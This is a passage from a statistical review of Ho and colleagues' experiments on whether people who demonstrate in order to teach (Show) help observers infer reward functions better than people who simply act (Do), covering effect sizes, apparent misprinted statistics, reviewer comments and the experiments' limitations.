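| Jumper tiles: Show against Do demonstrator | β = 0.90 | 0.551 | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.69) | 2.46 | +15 points |
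| Coloured tiles: told of the intent | β = 0.13 | 0.551 | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.14) | 1.14 | +3 points |
| Jumper tiles: told of the intent | β = −0.01 | 0.551 | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) | 0.99 | 0 points |

Teaching changed most features of people's paths by 0.5 to 1.25 standard deviations. Its effect on observers' answers was smaller, partly because a single answer also depends on the observer's attention, guesses and mistakes. The gain of 0.40 on the coloured tiles is large compared with the differences between demonstrators, at 1.2 times the standard deviation between them.

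Computer models of observers, which have no lapses of attention, produced similar results. After jumper demonstrations, the three models used by Ho and colleagues assigned the truth a probability 8 to 11 percentage points higher for Show participants than for Do participants, a standardised difference of 1.1 to 1.3. For the coloured tiles, the standardised difference was about 1.7 in the model that allowed for both teaching and non-teaching demonstrators.

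The intervals are wide. With 29 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.75 or more. It can easily miss smaller effects, and those it does detect will tend to look larger than they are. The interval for swerving, a measure chosen after the fact, almost reaches zero.

### Printed figures that do not agree

The largest discrepancy concerns how often people returned to a tile on the coloured-tile board. Ho and colleagues give averages of 1.38 and 0.10, with standard errors of 0.22 and 0.03. These imply

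$$t = \frac{1.38-0.10}{\sqrt{0.22^2+0.03^2}} \approx 5.8$$

but the paper prints 2.82. The printed *t* and its degrees of freedom both fit a standard error of about 0.45 in the Show group. One possible explanation is that the standard errors treat every round as a separate observation, while the test uses one average per participant.

Something similar seems to have happened with the three goals. If the printed standard errors of 0.17 described participants' averages, F would be about 10 instead of 16.17. They fit much better if each person contributes two scores, one for % and one for &, with a correlation of about −0.3. The same correlation gives an F of 4.9 for the difference between the two goals, close to the printed 4.77. People who took the less ambiguous way into % were therefore somewhat less likely to do so for &, which would make sense if many had a habit of making the sideways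 moves first. Averaging the two goals partly cancels out this habit, which makes the effect of teaching look larger. The effect is about 0.6 times the spread of scores for a single goal.

For revisits, *d* is 0.74 when calculated from the printed *t* and 1.5 when calculated from the printed standard errors. The difference is significant either way, but the first figure is safer. If it is correct, Show participants varied twice as much as the printed standard errors imply, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 around an average of 1.38. Ho and colleagues link to a public repository for their data and code, and recalculating each participant's average from the original moves would resolve the discrepancy.

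The other slips matter less:

- For total points won on the coloured tiles, Ho and colleagues print t = .026 with p = .80. A *t* of .026 would give a p-value of about .98, whereas .26 would give .80, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The corrected *d* is 0.07, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.58. Teachers may therefore have lost or gained up to about half a standard deviation without the test detecting it.
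- For the jumper observers, printing an odds ratio of 2.31 instead of 2.46 makes little difference: an observer starting at 70% would reach 84% instead of 85%. The printed Z supports the larger figure.
- Ho and colleagues name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing the fitted strength of the communicative goal between Show and Do. That test needs pairs, and the jumper groups had 41 and 39 unrelated members. The researchers presumably used the rank-sum test, which compares separate groups, and wrote down the wrong name.

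The parameter miscount behind the jumper Do group's significant result matters more, because it may also affect the 2018 test that rejected the doing model for seven of eight reward functions. Ho and colleagues counted one extra parameter per participant, but the observer's discount factor should count as a second. With two, the threshold for each reward function would rise from 42.6 to 76.8, and some of the seven rejections might no longer hold. The 2021 permutation test does not depend on this count, so the conclusion that Show and Do paths need different explanations still holds.

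### A consistent direction, but different sizes

Show demonstrations did better in both human samples and with every model observer that has a reported comparison. The benefit was larger for jumper observers than for coloured-tile observers (difference in coefficients = 0.50, SE = 0.21, p = .02). The jumper observers had 16 rounds to get used to a teacher's habits, which may explain part of the difference.

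The jumper estimate is also less certain than it looks. For the coloured tiles, the regression allowed for some demonstrators being easier to learn from than others. For the jumpers, Ho and colleagues list adjustments for the board, the participant and the trial number, but none for the demonstrator. Four observers watched each demonstrator and probably gave similar answers. If all four always did equally well, the standard error could be twice as large. The Show advantage would still be significant (Z of about 2.6), but the difference between the two experiments would no longer be.

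Telling observers about the demonstrator's intent had a significant effect in one of two experiments. The precision-weighted average of the two coefficients is 0.08 (standard error 0.06), which is not significant. An effect of that size would raise accuracy from 70% to about 72%, with an interval from just below 70% to 74%. Telling observers may help a little, but these two experiments are not enough to establish that.

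### Some rewards are much harder to teach

On the coloured tiles, the reward function affected observers' accuracy more than teaching did. Two randomly chosen reward functions would differ by about 1.04 in log odds on average, an odds ratio of 2.8, compared with an odds ratio of 1.49 for a Show path. The standard deviation between reward functions, 0.92 in log odds, is imprecise because there were only eight of them, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 0.6, is larger than the Show effect of 0.40.

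All eight reward functions used the same arrangement of tiles, so the result does not mean that a dangerous orange, for example, is always hard to teach. On another board, orange might be the easiest colour to learn about.

The regression also assumes that teaching helps equally with every reward function, since it lets overall accuracy vary between them but estimates a single Show effect. That assumption is probably wrong, because teachers have far fewer options when most colours are dangerous. The standard error of 0.11 therefore leaves out uncertainty that matters for predicting the benefit with a new reward function. A table of accuracy for Show and Do under each reward function would be more useful here than the average.

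### Not everyone who was asked to teach did

Individual teachers also differed a great deal. On the coloured tiles, the likelihood-ratio statistic averaged 13.50 (standard deviation 8.78) in the Show group and 3.47 (standard deviation 4.63) in the Do group. If the values follow a skewed (gamma) distribution with these averages and standard deviations, about 60% of Show participants and 10% of Do participants would exceed the 5% threshold for a test with four extra parameters. Milli and Dragan found similar shares, 70% and 10%, using a version of the model with fixed settings.

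The average Show effect may therefore understate how much people help when they do teach. If 60% of the Show group taught and the rest played like doers, an average coefficient of 0.40 would mean roughly 0.67 for those who taught, enough to raise an observer from 70% to 82%. This calculation is rough, because someone whose moves do not pass the test may still have taught a little. The average of 0.40 is still the right figure for predicting what happens when someone asks a group like this one to teach, because some of the group will not.

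### What the reviewers asked for

Ho and colleagues corrected some of the weaknesses that reviewers found in their 2016 draft. One reviewer pointed out that the draft reported averages without any measure of variance and mixed one-sided and two-sided tests. The published paper adds standard errors and uses two-sided *t*-tests throughout. The same reviewer did not understand why the degrees of freedom were fractions. They come from Welch's *t*-test, which does not assume that the two groups have equal variance, but the published paper does not explain this.

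Another reviewer thought that neither model fitted the coloured-tile paths well, because the likelihoods were very small and the two groups differed by only about 0.02. A long path normally has a very small likelihood because it is the product of many probabilities, but the objection to such a small difference was reasonable. The later likelihood ratios, which use every move by every participant, are much stronger evidence that the teaching model fits better than the doing model, but they do not measure how closely the better model matches people. A reviewer had suggested plotting the model's probabilities for different paths against people's choices, which would have shown this directly.

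Another reviewer suggested reporting how many points an agent would earn by following the rewards the algorithm had learned. The published paper does not report this.

### Instructions, audiences and small worlds

Participants practised the learner's job and were then asked to teach, so the experiments measure what people can do under those conditions, but not how often they would think of teaching unasked.

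Show participants had an audience, a partner who lacked information, and money that depended on that partner, while Do participants had none of these. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from being watched, which might make people play more carefully or more showily. A third group whose partner watched but already knew the rewards would separate the effect of being watched from the effect of having a partner who lacked information. Being watched does not obviously explain why teachers spread their visits over different safe colours, so it is a more serious worry for the swerves and the extra jumps.

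Observers also knew in advance all eight possible reward functions in one experiment and both kinds of jumper in the other. Someone learning to cook does not start with a complete list of possible rules. A longer or open-ended list might make teaching more valuable, because ordinary behaviour would leave more possibilities open. It might equally make teaching harder, because no short path could rule out all the alternatives.

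All the demonstrators and observers seem to have been paid online workers, and some probably hurried. Inattention in either group would make the Show advantage look smaller. But people who choose this work are used to following unusual instructions, and the results may not carry over to parents, craftsmen or engineers who teach a robot.

The researchers chose most of their measures because the model predicted a difference in them. This is a sensible way to test a model, but it misses anything teachers do that the model does not predict. There is also often more than one way to define a measure. For example, the share of coloured tiles gives a *d* of 0.82 when counted from the first coloured tile, while the 2021 regression on the whole path gives a coefficient of 2.59, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.4. The method sections of the three papers mention no preregistration (a public analysis plan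 written before data collection), so a reader cannot tell which definitions the researchers chose in advance.

No human observer had to use what they had learned on a new board. The observers' answers about the colours are a reasonable guide to what they had learned, but accuracy cannot be converted directly into points. A mistake about a colour loses 2 points a step on a board where that colour blocks the route, and none where it is out of the way.
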